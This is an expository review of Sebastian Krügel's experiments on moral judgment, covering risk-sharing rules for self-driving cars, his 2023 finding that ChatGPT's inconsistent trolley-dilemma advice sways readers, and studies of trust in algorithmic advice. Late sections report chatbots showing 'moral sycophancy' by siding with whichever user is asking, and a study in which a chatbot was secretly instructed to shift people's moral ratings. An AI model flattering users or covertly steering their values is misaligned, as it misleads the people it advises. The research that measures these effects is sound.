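# Sebastian Krügel on how ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice sways users

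## Krügel's career and his studies of self-driving cars

Sebastian Krügel is a German economist and AI ethicist who runs experiments on how people judge and decide when they get advice from a machine. He is best known for a 2023 study with Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl, which found that ChatGPT's inconsistent advice on a moral dilemma swayed people who read it. He and Uhl have also spent several years studying how self-driving cars should distribute risk among people on the road.

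Krügel studied engineering and economics before turning to ethics. His University of Hohenheim staff page, *Dr. Dr. Sebastian Krügel*, lists a diploma in business and engineering from Jena (2005), a master's degree in economics from California State University, Fullerton (2008) and a doctorate in economics from Friedrich Schiller University Jena (2013). He worked at the Max Planck Institute of Economics in Jena until 2015 and then at Justus Liebig University Giessen until 2020. He turned to technology when he joined a research group on the ethics of digitalization at the Technical University of Munich (2020–21). He then spent three years at TH Ingolstadt, a university of applied sciences in Bavaria, where he was working when the ChatGPT study appeared. In 2024 he earned a second doctorate in Munich, on the risk ethics of autonomous vehicles, under Uhl's supervision. Since 2025 he has been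 a senior research associate at Hohenheim, in Stuttgart, where Uhl holds the chair. In February 2026 he completed his habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, in economics at Giessen, according to the University of Hohenheim's *Current affairs* page.

### Trolley dilemmas and advice experiments

Much of this work starts from the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments that goes back to a 1967 essay by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch dilemma, someone can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person instead. In the bridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path.

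In both cases, one person dies and five are saved. A utilitarian, who favours the act with the best total outcome, would therefore approve of both the switch and the push. Immanuel Kant's ethics forbids using a person merely as a means, even to save more lives. A Kantian would condemn the push because it uses the stranger's body to stop the trolley. Flipping the switch would save the five even if the side track were empty, so it does not obviously use the person there as a means, though a Kantian may object to it on other grounds.

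Most people's answers reflect this difference. Large majorities would divert the trolley (92 percent in one of Krügel's American samples). Far fewer approve of the push, and in most surveys a majority rejects it, though the shares vary considerably with country and wording. This matters when interpreting experiments on advice, because advice can do little to increase agreement with a judgment that nearly everyone already shares.

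To measure how advice affects such judgments, researchers use a randomized vignette experiment. Every participant reads a vignette, a short written description of the same dilemma, along with a piece of advice, and then judges the act. Participants are randomly assigned advice for or against the act. This makes the two groups similar on average in age, temperament and prior moral opinion, so a difference between their answers that is too large for chance must come from the advice. If, to take invented figures, 60 percent of the people advised to push approve of pushing and 40 percent of those advised against it do, the effect of the advice is the difference, 20 percentage points.

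The number is an average, so it does not identify the individuals who changed their minds. Without a third group that gets no advice, it also cannot show whether one of the two texts caused the whole difference. Experimenters can also randomize the stated source, so that some participants believe a machine wrote the advice and others believe a person did. If the effect is equally large in both cases, the label made no difference. Experimenters often add a comprehension check that asks who gave the advice or what it said, and exclude participants who answer wrongly. This removes careless readers but leaves a sample that is more attentive than the public.

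Krügel's self-driving car studies use the same method as his ChatGPT study, but they vary a fact about the traffic from group to group instead of a piece of advice.

### Risk on ordinary roads

Early public surveys about self-driving cars mostly adapted the switch dilemma, so that a car must either hit several pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel's Munich dissertation (2024), argues that the ethicists behind this literature and the engineers who study self-driving cars address different questions. The ethicists assume that a crash is certain and ask who should die, while the engineers want to prevent the crash, and many of them dismiss trolley cases as implausible or too rare to deserve attention. Some philosophers side with the engineers. Johannes Himmelreich points out that a car with enough control left to choose its victim is probably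 not in an unavoidable accident, and Davnall argues that emergency braking would always be better than swerving.

Krügel argues that the moral choice begins long before an emergency. A car that moves away from a cycle lane is less likely to hit a cyclist but more likely to hit oncoming traffic. Braking doesn't avoid this choice, because every position in the lane distributes risk in some way, and the choice comes up on every trip. Human drivers make it by instinct, but a programmed car needs a rule. Manufacturers have considered which rule to use. Krügel cites patents from Google and Waymo for cars that compare manoeuvres by weighing risks to other road users as well as their own, and that could leave extra room for a truck or a cyclist.

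Two candidate rules lead to different choices here. One minimizes the total probability of a collision. The other minimizes expected harm, the sum Σ pᵢsᵢ over all road users, where pᵢ is the probability of hitting road user i and sᵢ is the severity of that collision. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a self-driving car can drive in one of two positions between another car and a cyclist. Hitting the other car has severity 1, hitting the cyclist has severity 10, and the self-driving car cannot hit both.

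| Position | Chance of hitting the car | Chance of hitting the cyclist | Total probability | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.010 × 1 + 0.002 × 10 = 0.030 |
| B | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.015 × 1 + 0.001 × 10 = 0.025 |

A rule that minimizes collisions picks A. A rule that minimizes expected harm picks B, which halves the cyclist's risk but leads to a third more collisions overall and raises the other car's chance of a collision by half. The second rule's choice also depends on the severity assigned to the cyclist, since at any value below 5 it would pick A too. Sensors can't determine that value, because choosing it is partly a moral decision.

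Expected harm also has critics. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, on whose work Krügel relies heavily, observes that people do not always consider two risks with the same expected value equally serious, and that they may want to give rare disasters extra weight. A duty-based rule does no better, because extending the duty not to harm others to a duty never to raise anyone's risk of harm would make driving, and even social life in its present form, hardly possible.

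### What the participants chose

Some critics of trolley surveys had suspected that moral judgments change fundamentally once outcomes are uncertain. Krügel and Uhl (2022) tested this in *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, which reports three online studies with 1,011 US residents, each of whom saw one dilemma. In the standard switch dilemma, 92 percent would divert the trolley, sacrificing one person to save five. When the five had a 1 percent chance of getting out of the way, 91 percent still would. The second study used chances of 20, 50 and 80 percent. Support for diverting the trolley fell as the chance rose, but was still 49 percent when the chance was 80 percent.

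The third study replaced the trolley with an empty self-driving car where the lane narrowed, with five road workers on one side and one on the other. The single worker always faced a 1 percent chance of an accident, while the chance for the five was 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 percent. At equal odds, 90 percent of participants chose to put the single worker at risk. That share declined as the risk to the five fell, much as it had with the trolley, even though the dangers were a hundred times smaller.

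When five people each face a 0.2 chance of death, the expected number of deaths is one, the same as if the trolley is diverted. A person who minimizes expected deaths would be indifferent at that point, and the participants were split almost evenly, at 49 percent. A person who minimizes the probability of a fatal accident would have stopped diverting the trolley as soon as the five had any chance of escape, and hardly anyone did. Still, the participants' choices fit expected harm only loosely. At a 50 percent chance of escape, 2.5 of the five would be expected to die, so a person minimizing expected deaths would still divert the trolley, but some participants had already stopped choosing to divert it. Krügel and Uhl conclude only that their participants want a balance of probability and severity, and the data support little more than that.

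In 2021 Krügel and Uhl, with Bryn Balcombe, surveyed 1,138 Americans about what a self-driving car should do after a collision. The car had two possible manoeuvres, and in some scenarios it would behave properly after only one of them, by stopping, calling the police and recording the accident. The victims died either way, so a calculation of expected harm would ignore this difference. Krügel reports that the difference substantially changed which manoeuvre participants chose and how moral they found it. Most participants also believed that self-driving cars already had these abilities, which was often untrue. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her as it pulled over.

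In their next study, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) let people position the car themselves. The preprint's final version came out in the journal *Scientific Reports* in 2024. Participants in Germany saw a yellow self-driving car between two other road users and could slide it sideways in 99 steps. The closer it came to a neighbour, the more likely a collision with that neighbour became, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position minimized the total probability of a collision, and red bars on the screen showed the risk on each side. Across 29 situations, the researchers varied the number of passengers in the neighbouring cars, replaced one car with a cyclist, and seated some participants in the yellow car. Of the 4,104 people who started, 1,807 (44 percent) answered both control questions correctly and took part. The survey provider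 matched this sample to the German population by age, gender and federal state, but it includes only people who understood a rather abstract task.

Participants left the car almost exactly in the middle when there was one passenger on each side, and on average moved it towards the emptier vehicle when the numbers were unequal. By the preprint's estimates, going from one passenger against one to five against one shifted the position of an empty self-driving car by only about nine of the 99 steps. In a few situations, mostly when the fuller car was on the right, the average position did not differ reliably from the middle. Krügel and Uhl suspect that this reflects a habit of German drivers, who must keep a lane free for emergency vehicles. Participants gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one passenger, but in the direct comparison of one against one the difference could well be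 due to chance (p = 0.088).

More surprisingly, participants in the German survey who imagined themselves inside the yellow car positioned it much as the others did, and so accepted a higher risk of their own death to spare a fuller car. When the researchers invited some of them back and asked 51 to find the safest spot for themselves, the average answer was 49.5, the middle, so they had not misread the task. In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan had described a "social dilemma" in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, but did not want to buy one. Krügel and Uhl infer that this dilemma may ease when death is only a possibility, much as a person might enter a burning building to save a child if there is some hope of surviving.

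That inference goes too far. The survey asked where the car should drive, whereas the 2016 dilemma appeared when people said what they would buy. Participants in 2016 also morally approved of self-sacrificing cars when they imagined themselves or a relative on board, though less strongly. The German data suggest that people favour themselves less when the stakes are small probabilities. They don't show whether people would pay for a car that acts on this principle, because participants gave up nothing by moving a slider. An experiment in which participants lose real money whenever "their" car crashes would be a harder test.

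Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, surveyed almost 11,000 people in eight countries on the same question. The preprint appeared in January 2025 and the journal version in *Transportation Research Part A* that November. In every country, the vast majority departed from the rule of minimizing accident probability by also weighing severity, and the results differed little between countries. Passengers and onlookers again did not differ. Participants gave cyclists no bonus beyond what their greater vulnerability would justify, which casts further doubt on the faint preference in the German survey.

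From this Krügel and Uhl conclude that a global consensus is easier to reach on risk than on crashes. They are comparing their results with those of the Moral Machine, a website that collected almost 40 million judgments on unavoidable accidents. Countries there fell into three moral clusters, which differed in matters such as how strongly people favoured the young over the old, but a preference for saving more people over fewer was strong worldwide. Some of the new consensus may therefore reflect an easier question, about how many people are in danger rather than who they are.

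Self-driving cars seem able to protect others without taking on much more risk themselves. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compares ways of planning a car's path. A planner that counted everyone's risk lowered the risk to each other road user by between 8.4 and 22.3 percent compared with a purely self-interested planner, and only slightly raised the risk to the car itself. A purely altruistic planner performed worst because it put so much risk on its own vehicle.

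### Should laypeople's judgments guide the machine?

All these surveys rest on the premise that public opinion is relevant to how a machine ought to behave. Krügel argues that everyone on the road is exposed to the risks of the car's choices, so everyone has a claim to a say in them. Following Hansson, he calls it a technocratic fallacy to infer that engineers, because they can calculate how much danger a manoeuvre creates, are also competent to decide whether that danger is acceptable. Nor can engineers take the answer from moral theory, which has no settled account of risk. Krügel and Uhl go further and suggest that a driving algorithm trained on the judgments of a representative sample could help build consensus, on the view that imposing a risk is acceptable if the people affected agree to it.

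Krügel sets out several versions of the standard objection that what people prefer does not settle what is right. Sven Nyholm complains that surveys only count preferences, whereas ethics requires weighing the arguments for and against each option. John Harris does not want matters of life and death decided by gut reactions to short stories. Björn Lundgren notes that a majority's preferences may be racist or otherwise bad, and that a car would be no better for following them. Most participants also have little experience with self-driving cars and may think differently once they have some.

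Krügel's studies include risk, which is a good reply to the old complaint that trolley surveys ignore it. His reply to Nyholm and Lundgren is weaker. The appeal to consensus does not answer them, because an average does not show that people agree. A sample that splits 49 to 51 has not consented to anything, and the people in the car that gets less room may be the ones who voted against it. The surveys are better evidence of what the public would tolerate, and better grounds for warning manufacturers that they ought to disclose it if their cars follow a different rule. Krügel and Uhl also make this narrower argument, which holds even if the majority is wrong.

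Even this modest use assumes that people's answers reflect stable views of their own. A survey can't measure what the public thinks about sacrificing one person to save five if a paragraph of advice changes it.

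## What the 2023 ChatGPT study found and whether its argument holds

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) argue that ChatGPT gives inconsistent moral advice, that this advice sways people who read it, and that readers underestimate how much it sways them. They conclude that ChatGPT corrupts readers' moral judgment instead of improving it. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

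### The experiment

On 14 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. They varied the wording and started a new conversation for each prompt so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and some against it, and the researchers kept three of each.

A week later they recruited 1,851 US residents from an online panel and paid each $1.25 for about five minutes. Every participant read the switch dilemma or the bridge dilemma and one of the six answers, then judged whether the sacrifice was right. The researchers told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT, which they described as an AI chatbot that imitates human conversation. The others read the same text attributed to an unnamed "moral advisor", with no mention of ChatGPT. The two dilemmas,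 two directions of advice, two sources and three versions of each text made 24 conditions.

After making their judgment, participants answered two comprehension questions about who had given the advice and what it recommended. The analysis covers only the 767 people (41 percent) who answered both correctly. The researchers had stated this rule in a preregistration, a plan filed before they collected any data.

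### How inconsistent is the advice?

Six contradictory answers were enough to run the experiment, but they are weak evidence about ChatGPT. Krügel and his co-authors don't report how many answers they collected or how often each side came up. They also varied the wording of the question, so they can't tell whether the answers differed because of the wording or by chance, as a chatbot's answers to an identical question can. And their questions didn't say how the one person would die. Someone can consistently approve of diverting a trolley with a switch and condemn pushing a person in front of it, and so have no single answer to whether it is right to sacrifice one person for five.

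ChatGPT soon learned to recognise the trolley dilemma and stopped taking a side, as Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) note in a follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, got clearer answers by requiring a yes or no. For each dilemma, they sent the same prompt 1,000 times to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the "reasoning" model o1-mini, which works through intermediate steps before it answers.

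| Dilemma and model | Yes | No | Evasive answer | Refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Switch, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Bridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Bridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

GPT-4o's answers to the lever dilemma are better evidence of inconsistency than the six texts from 2022, because the prompt never changed. But GPT-4o answered the push dilemma consistently, and o1-mini's answers to the lever dilemma hardly ever varied. Pfeffer and colleagues see a "utilitarian turn" that came with greater logical ability, though they acknowledge they tried only one wording per dilemma.

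Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with four OpenAI models and several wordings. GPT-4o's answers favored pulling the lever 30 percent of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14 percent of the time nine days later, with the same prompt and model version. The figure was 100 percent when Himmelreich described the scenario instead of referring to "the Trolley Problem", and 99 percent when he asked whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible". GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, answered yes every time even with the original wording, so reasoning can't be what makes a model's answers about the lever utilitarian. The finding on the push partly held up. GPT-4o's answers never endorsed the push under any wording, while those of the reasoning models o3-mini and o3 did so 71 and 43 percent of the time when the prompt described the scene.

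Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's low figure to safety refusals, which he thinks the phrase "Should I…?" triggers. His own data don't quite fit this explanation. The prompt that described the scenario changed only the opening sentence and kept "Should I", yet GPT-4o answered yes every time. The model may instead hedge when a prompt names a famous puzzle.

Similar problems appear in other dilemmas. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models had a stronger omission bias than people, meaning they preferred doing nothing even when action would help more people. Unlike people, they also had a yes–no bias towards answering "no", so rewording a question in a logically equivalent way could reverse their advice. According to *New research reveals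 hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), both biases were strong in a version of Llama that its developers had tuned as a chatbot, but absent from the same model before tuning.

Newer models still give inconsistent moral judgments, but the inconsistency may matter less than it seems to. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials. Every configuration was biased in some irrelevant way, such as by favouring the word "yes", an option's position, or the affirmative verdict itself. Yet when the models stated a decision in their own words and a second model classified it, the decisions agreed well with the models' numerical ratings (median correlation 0.87). Much of the inconsistency therefore comes from forcing an answer into one word, whereas people who ask a chatbot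 for advice usually get paragraphs, as Krügel did in 2022.

However, Huang kept the wording of each story fixed, while users tell their stories in their own words. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, rewrote 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Trivial edits changed 7.5 percent of the verdicts of four models from 2024 and 2025, about as many as one would expect to change from asking again. Retelling the same conflict from another point of view changed 24.3 percent.

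Some of this dependence on the narrator is flattery. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses the term "moral sycophancy" for a model's tendency to take the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is. In earlier work that van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite, models endorsed both parties in nearly half of such cases. This advice is inconsistent but not random. It should affect people differently from random advice because it mostly confirms what they already think, whereas random advice would contradict about half of them.

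### How far does the advice move people?

Advice had the largest effect in the bridge dilemma. The table shows the share of participants who approved of the push in the original experiment and in a May 2023 repeat, which reused two of the six texts.

| Experiment and stated source | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Effect of advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2022, moral advisor | 72% | 17% | 55 points |
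| December 2022, ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| May 2023, moral advisor | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| May 2023, ChatGPT | 70% | 27% | 43 points |

These effects are very large for a paragraph of text, enough to turn a majority against the push into a majority for it. The advice also had a statistically significant effect in the switch dilemma (p < 0.001 with either source).

Krügel and colleagues describe the effect as "almost the same" whether or not people knew that ChatGPT was the source, but in the bridge dilemma it was 55 points when they didn't know and 38 when they did. The test for a difference gave p = 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the two effects were really equal, a gap at least this large would still turn up in about 5 percent of experiments. This result doesn't show that the effects are equal, because a test can miss a real difference when the groups are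 too small. Dividing the 17-point gap by the reported test statistic of 1.93 gives a standard error of roughly 9 points, which puts the 95 percent confidence interval at about 0 to 34 points. Naming ChatGPT may therefore have done nothing, or it may have removed more than half of the effect. To show that two effects are practically equal, researchers must first say how small a difference they would ignore and then rule out anything larger, which this sample could not have done for any modest margin.

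The exclusion of 59 percent of the participants is a bigger worry, because it may bias the comparison. The comprehension checks came after the judgment, so the advice could have influenced who passed them. If some people who rejected the advice later misremembered it as agreeing with them, they would have failed the check and been excluded, and the remaining participants would have followed the advice more often than the full sample did. Preregistration shows that the researchers didn't choose the exclusion rule to suit their results, but it can't remove this bias. If the advice had no effect on the people they excluded, and every group lost a similar share, the effects in the full sample would still be large, at about 23 points for the moral advisor and 16 for ChatGPT. The paper doesn't include the results for all 1,851 participants, which would settle the question.

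The study also had no group without advice. It compared only people who read opposite advice, so it is unclear which text swayed them. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* wrongly describes it as comparing readers of the advice with people who read none. The text in favour of the push probably swayed more people than the text against it, since most people reject the push in surveys, but that is an inference from other samples.

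Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, tried to fill this gap by testing 1,925 people in Japan. Of the 111 who judged the dilemmas without advice, 50.5 percent approved of the switch and 22.5 percent of the push. The other 1,814 read advice written by GPT-4 and attributed either to ChatGPT or to an expert. The advice shifted answers in both directions in the switch dilemma. It made no detectable difference in the bridge dilemma (p = 0.306), where Krügel had found a large effect.

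Ikeda's comparison group is small and comes from an earlier survey in which people answered several tasks in a row. But this weakness doesn't explain the null result in the bridge dilemma. If advice swayed people as much as it did in Krügel's study, the groups that read opposite texts should have differed from each other, and with about 113 people in each, a gap of 40 or 50 points would have been hard to miss. Ikeda reports no comprehension check, so careless readers may have diluted the effect, although Ikeda did find an effect in the switch dilemma in the same survey. Ikeda suggests that logical arguments do little to change a judgment driven by strong negative feelings, perhaps especially in Japan. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why Americans given the same dilemma were so easily swayed.

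The survey also included two choices outside ethics. Advice changed whether people chose 90,000 yen now or 100,000 yen in a year, except when ChatGPT recommended the smaller sum. Advice to choose a male surgeon with 20 years' experience over a female surgeon with 30 made more people choose the man, but advice to choose the woman had little effect.

Two studies from 2026 replaced the single paragraph with a conversation. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong discuss minor wrongs with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. On a nine-point scale of immorality, ratings that started low rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and ratings that started high fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Both changes persisted two weeks later. But the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where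 extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. Ratings in the control conversations started near the middle, so they would not reveal such a drift. Teng and colleagues say further analyses rule it out, but with so few participants the result needs repeating.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that advice had no effect on decisions about real money. Participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to charity if they won. They pledged £25.80 on average after talking to GPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Participants still found the chatbot much more convincing than the human advisors. The chatbot probably had no effect because it put little pressure on them. Asked directly, the model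 gave the whole £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 trials, but in conversation it recommended £36.70 on average when it named a sum, and it endorsed the user's plan 87 percent of the time. Krügel's participants, by contrast, read a text that firmly took one side regardless of their own views. The two findings are compatible, and together they suggest that the danger depends heavily on how the chatbot behaves.

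### Do people notice?

Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80 percent said yes. For the others, the researchers reversed the judgment to get the answer each person believed they would have given alone.

Nobody can check such a belief for an individual, but researchers can check it for a group, because about the same share of each randomized group would have approved of the push without advice. In an invented example, 70 of 100 people advised to push approve, compared with 20 of 100 advised against it. If ten people in each group say the advice changed their minds, their answers imply that 60 and 30 would have approved without it. The remaining gap of 30 points is influence that the groups did not recognize.

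The gap persisted in both dilemmas and with both sources of advice (p < 0.01 each time). It shrank reliably only when a moral advisor commented on the bridge dilemma. The test is clever and supports the claim that people as a group underestimate the influence of advice, but it is weaker evidence of why they do. Some participants may have known that they had followed the advice and disliked admitting it, and others may have found the argument convincing and forgotten ever doubting it.

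The answers also look noisy. A fifth of the participants said they would have judged differently without the advice. If all of them had been retracting judgments that matched the advice, the gap should have narrowed noticeably. It mostly didn't narrow by much, so some of them must have gone against the advice and then said they would have agreed with it if they had never read it. A few people may react against advice in this way, but others probably misread the question.

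Participants trusted one another's judgment less than their own. Only 67 percent thought the others would have made the same judgment without advice, and 79 percent considered themselves more ethical than the other participants, although at most half of any group can be above its median. Krügel and colleagues see this overconfidence as a possible reason people miss the influence on themselves. That explanation fits the results, but overconfidence is a general human failing, and participants underestimated the influence of the moral advisor as well as that of ChatGPT.

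The result casts doubt on one of Ikeda's findings. Ikeda reports that people who worry about making wrong decisions are more easily influenced by advice, while those who trust AI are not. To measure influence, he compared each person's answer with the one they said they would have given alone. If people are poor judges of what they would have answered alone, he may have measured who admits to being influenced rather than who was.

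### Does ChatGPT corrupt moral judgment?

In the abstract of the published paper, Krügel and his co-authors write that ChatGPT "corrupts" users' moral judgment, but in the discussion they write only that it "threatens to corrupt" it. They also used the more cautious wording in the abstract of the earlier preprint, *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023). The stronger wording first appeared in the published version, though the data were the same.

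The data fit the cautious version better. To corrupt a judgment is to make it worse, and the experiment measured whether judgments changed, without any standard of which were right. Whether random advice makes judgments worse depends on that standard. If *a* is the share of people who would judge correctly on their own, and *f* is the share who adopt whatever advice they get, regardless of whether they would have been right, then advice chosen by coin toss changes the share who judge correctly to (1 − *f*)*a* + *f*/2, which is always closer to one half. For example, if 80 percent of people would reject the push unaided and 40 percent adopt the advice, 68 percent will reject it. That lowers the share of correct judgments from 80 to 68 percent if the push is wrong, but raises it from 20 to 32 percent if the push is right. Krügel can still reasonably object that a moral judgment shouldn't depend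 on a coin toss, even when the toss leads to the right answer. This objection is about how people reach their judgments, so it doesn't require knowing whether the push is right.

If we replace the coin with an advisor who is right with probability *r*, the share of correct judgments becomes (1 − *f*)*a* + *fr*. This is higher than *a* whenever *r* is, so influence improves judgment as long as the advisor is right more often than the people it advises. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, believes that language models already meet this condition. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he calls their moral reasoning "way better" than the average person's. Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* likewise calls current systems "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median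 human".

Much of the evidence for this view consists of ratings. The magazine describes a study in which 900 online evaluators found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people without knowing which was which, and the adults rated GPT-4's higher. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that quick verdicts from crowd workers are no reason to doubt an answer that Appiah has thought about at length. Krügel's experiment strengthens this objection, because members of the same sort of online panel accepted opposite conclusions from texts that he and his co-authors call "not particularly deep".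 Their approval may therefore measure little more than how persuasive a text is.

Models do worse on tests that score the reasoning itself. On the MoReBench benchmark, they met only 41.5 percent of the logical criteria on average, according to MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*. The fairness of such tests is disputed, and Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) re-examines the pessimistic results. No one has measured *r* and *a* on the same questions by a standard that both sides accept, and it is hard to see how anyone could for dilemmas like the push, on which philosophers disagree.

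Krügel and his co-authors wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT could improve moral judgment if its advice were consistent. Two years later, o1-mini was almost perfectly consistent in its answers to the lever dilemma, and Pfeffer and colleagues, including Krügel, worried that millions of users would absorb its utilitarian leaning. Their worry was reasonable, because a consistent advisor that is wrong misleads everyone in the same direction, while a random advisor's errors partly cancel out across a population. The 2023 claim also holds only if people follow advice because it is good, or at least follow good advice more readily. Krügel's later experiment suggests that they don't, since advice swayed people as much without reasons as with them.

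## Why people follow the advice: the source and the reasons

People may follow advice because they trust the advisor or because the reasons convince them. Here, people count as trusting an advisor if they follow its advice, and an advisor is trustworthy if it deserves that trust. Ethics guidelines for AI usually assume that people will trust a system once its makers have made it trustworthy, for instance by disclosing what data it learned from. But people can trust a system more than its abilities justify. Researchers call this overtrust, according to *The concept of trust in interdisciplinary research on human AI interaction*, an overview from the Bavarian research institute bidt.

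Trusting an advisor's word also differs from being convinced by its reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, illustrate this with a physicist and a friend. A person defers if they believe there are more than four phases of matter because a prominent physicist says so and they can't check the claim themselves. But if a friend talks them out of a flashy mountain bike by reminding them that they only want to ride five flat miles to work, they can see that the friend is right. People who defer need a trustworthy advisor, while people who follow reasons don't, because a good reason is just as good when a liar offers it. Many philosophers object to deference in ethics even when the advisor is reliable, since a person who thinks eating meat is wrong only because a priest or a professor said so doesn't understand why.

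### Does it matter who gives the advice?

Before ChatGPT existed, Krügel tested whether people care about an advisor's trustworthiness. *Zombies in the Loop?* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2022) reports three online experiments run in March 2021 with 2,017 US residents, and analyses the responses of the 1,593 who passed a comprehension check. Each participant imagined being a recruiter, a prosecutor or a health official who had to choose between a friend and a stranger. The recruiter had to hire one of the two and considered the stranger better suited. The prosecutor had to raid one of two firms suspected of money laundering, one of which was run by the friend. The health official had to give one of the two people the next place on the waiting list for a kidney.

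An advisor then told participants, without giving a reason, that favouring the friend was ethically acceptable or that it was unacceptable. Participants answered on a 100-point slider, and the researchers counted any answer on the friend's side of the midpoint as favouring the friend.

| Stated source of the advice | Favoured the friend when told it was unacceptable | Favoured the friend when told it was acceptable | Effect of advice |
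| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impartial human | 23% | 43% | 20 points |
| Algorithm modelled on impartial humans | 20% | 34% | 14 points |
| Algorithm of unknown basis | 21% | 32% | 11 points |
| Algorithm modelled on convicted criminals | 15% | 36% | 21 points |
| Human convict | 28% | 27% | −1 point |

Earlier research found evidence of both algorithm aversion, giving a machine's advice less weight than the same advice from a person, and algorithm appreciation, giving it more. Krügel and colleagues found neither when they compared the impartial human with the algorithm modelled on impartial humans, but the comparison is imprecise. The human's advice moved answers on the slider by 16 points and the algorithm's by 13, with a standard error of about 5 points for the difference. The human's effect could therefore have been up to 13 points larger than the algorithm's or up to 7 points smaller.

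Krügel's participants were also unlikely to show algorithm aversion. In the best-known experiments on it, people turned against an algorithm after watching it make mistakes, and none of Krügel's participants saw theirs make one. That may be realistic for moral advice, since people seldom agree on whether such advice was a mistake.

People still followed the algorithm's advice when its basis was hidden. The advice had only a marginally significant effect on their choices (p = 0.058), but their answers on the slider showed a clear shift of 11 points. This shift came mainly from the hiring and prosecution scenarios, while the advice made little difference to who got the kidney. *Context-Dependency of Trust in AI-based Systems* (Krügel, Richter and Uhl, 2025) has since focused on such differences between settings.

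Participants ignored a human convict but followed an algorithm that imitated convicts about as much as they followed an impartial human. Compared with their response to the human convict, this is algorithm appreciation. Krügel and his co-authors suspect motivated reasoning, in which people assumed the best about the algorithm because they wanted help with an unpleasant choice. Participants may also have thought that no employer would give recruiters an untested algorithm, or that the pooled judgments of many convicts are sounder than one convict's opinion. The researchers concede that the algorithm may not have deserved distrust, because criminals may know what is right and still do something else. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people apply different standards to humans and machines than that they trust untrustworthy machines.

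Even the difference in standards needs some caution, because the researchers did not randomly assign participants to the convict or the algorithm. They ran the algorithm groups first and the human convict groups afterwards. Men made up 60 to 67 percent of the people advised by the convict, compared with 35 to 46 percent of those advised by the algorithm. When the researchers adjusted for sex, age and several attitudes, the gap between the two effects shrank only from 16 to 14 points on the slider. This adjustment accounts for men favouring the friend more often, but not for men reacting less to advice. The comparisons of the impartial human with the unexplained algorithm and with the convict algorithm are also between separate experiments, although all three recruited from the same panel in the same month.

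Afterwards, 21 to 26 percent of participants, depending on the advice and the type of advisor, said they would have judged differently without the advice, and 51 to 60 percent believed that most other participants would have. Krügel and his co-authors conclude that people underestimate the influence on themselves, but these figures don't show that. If opposite advice moves choices 20 points apart, it may have changed the choice of only about one person in ten in each group, fewer than the share who admitted to being influenced. More people may have changed their minds in ways that cancelled out, or moved the slider without crossing the midpoint. Still, the larger error seems to be the belief that most others were swayed. The group comparison in the 2023 ChatGPT study is better evidence of underestimation.

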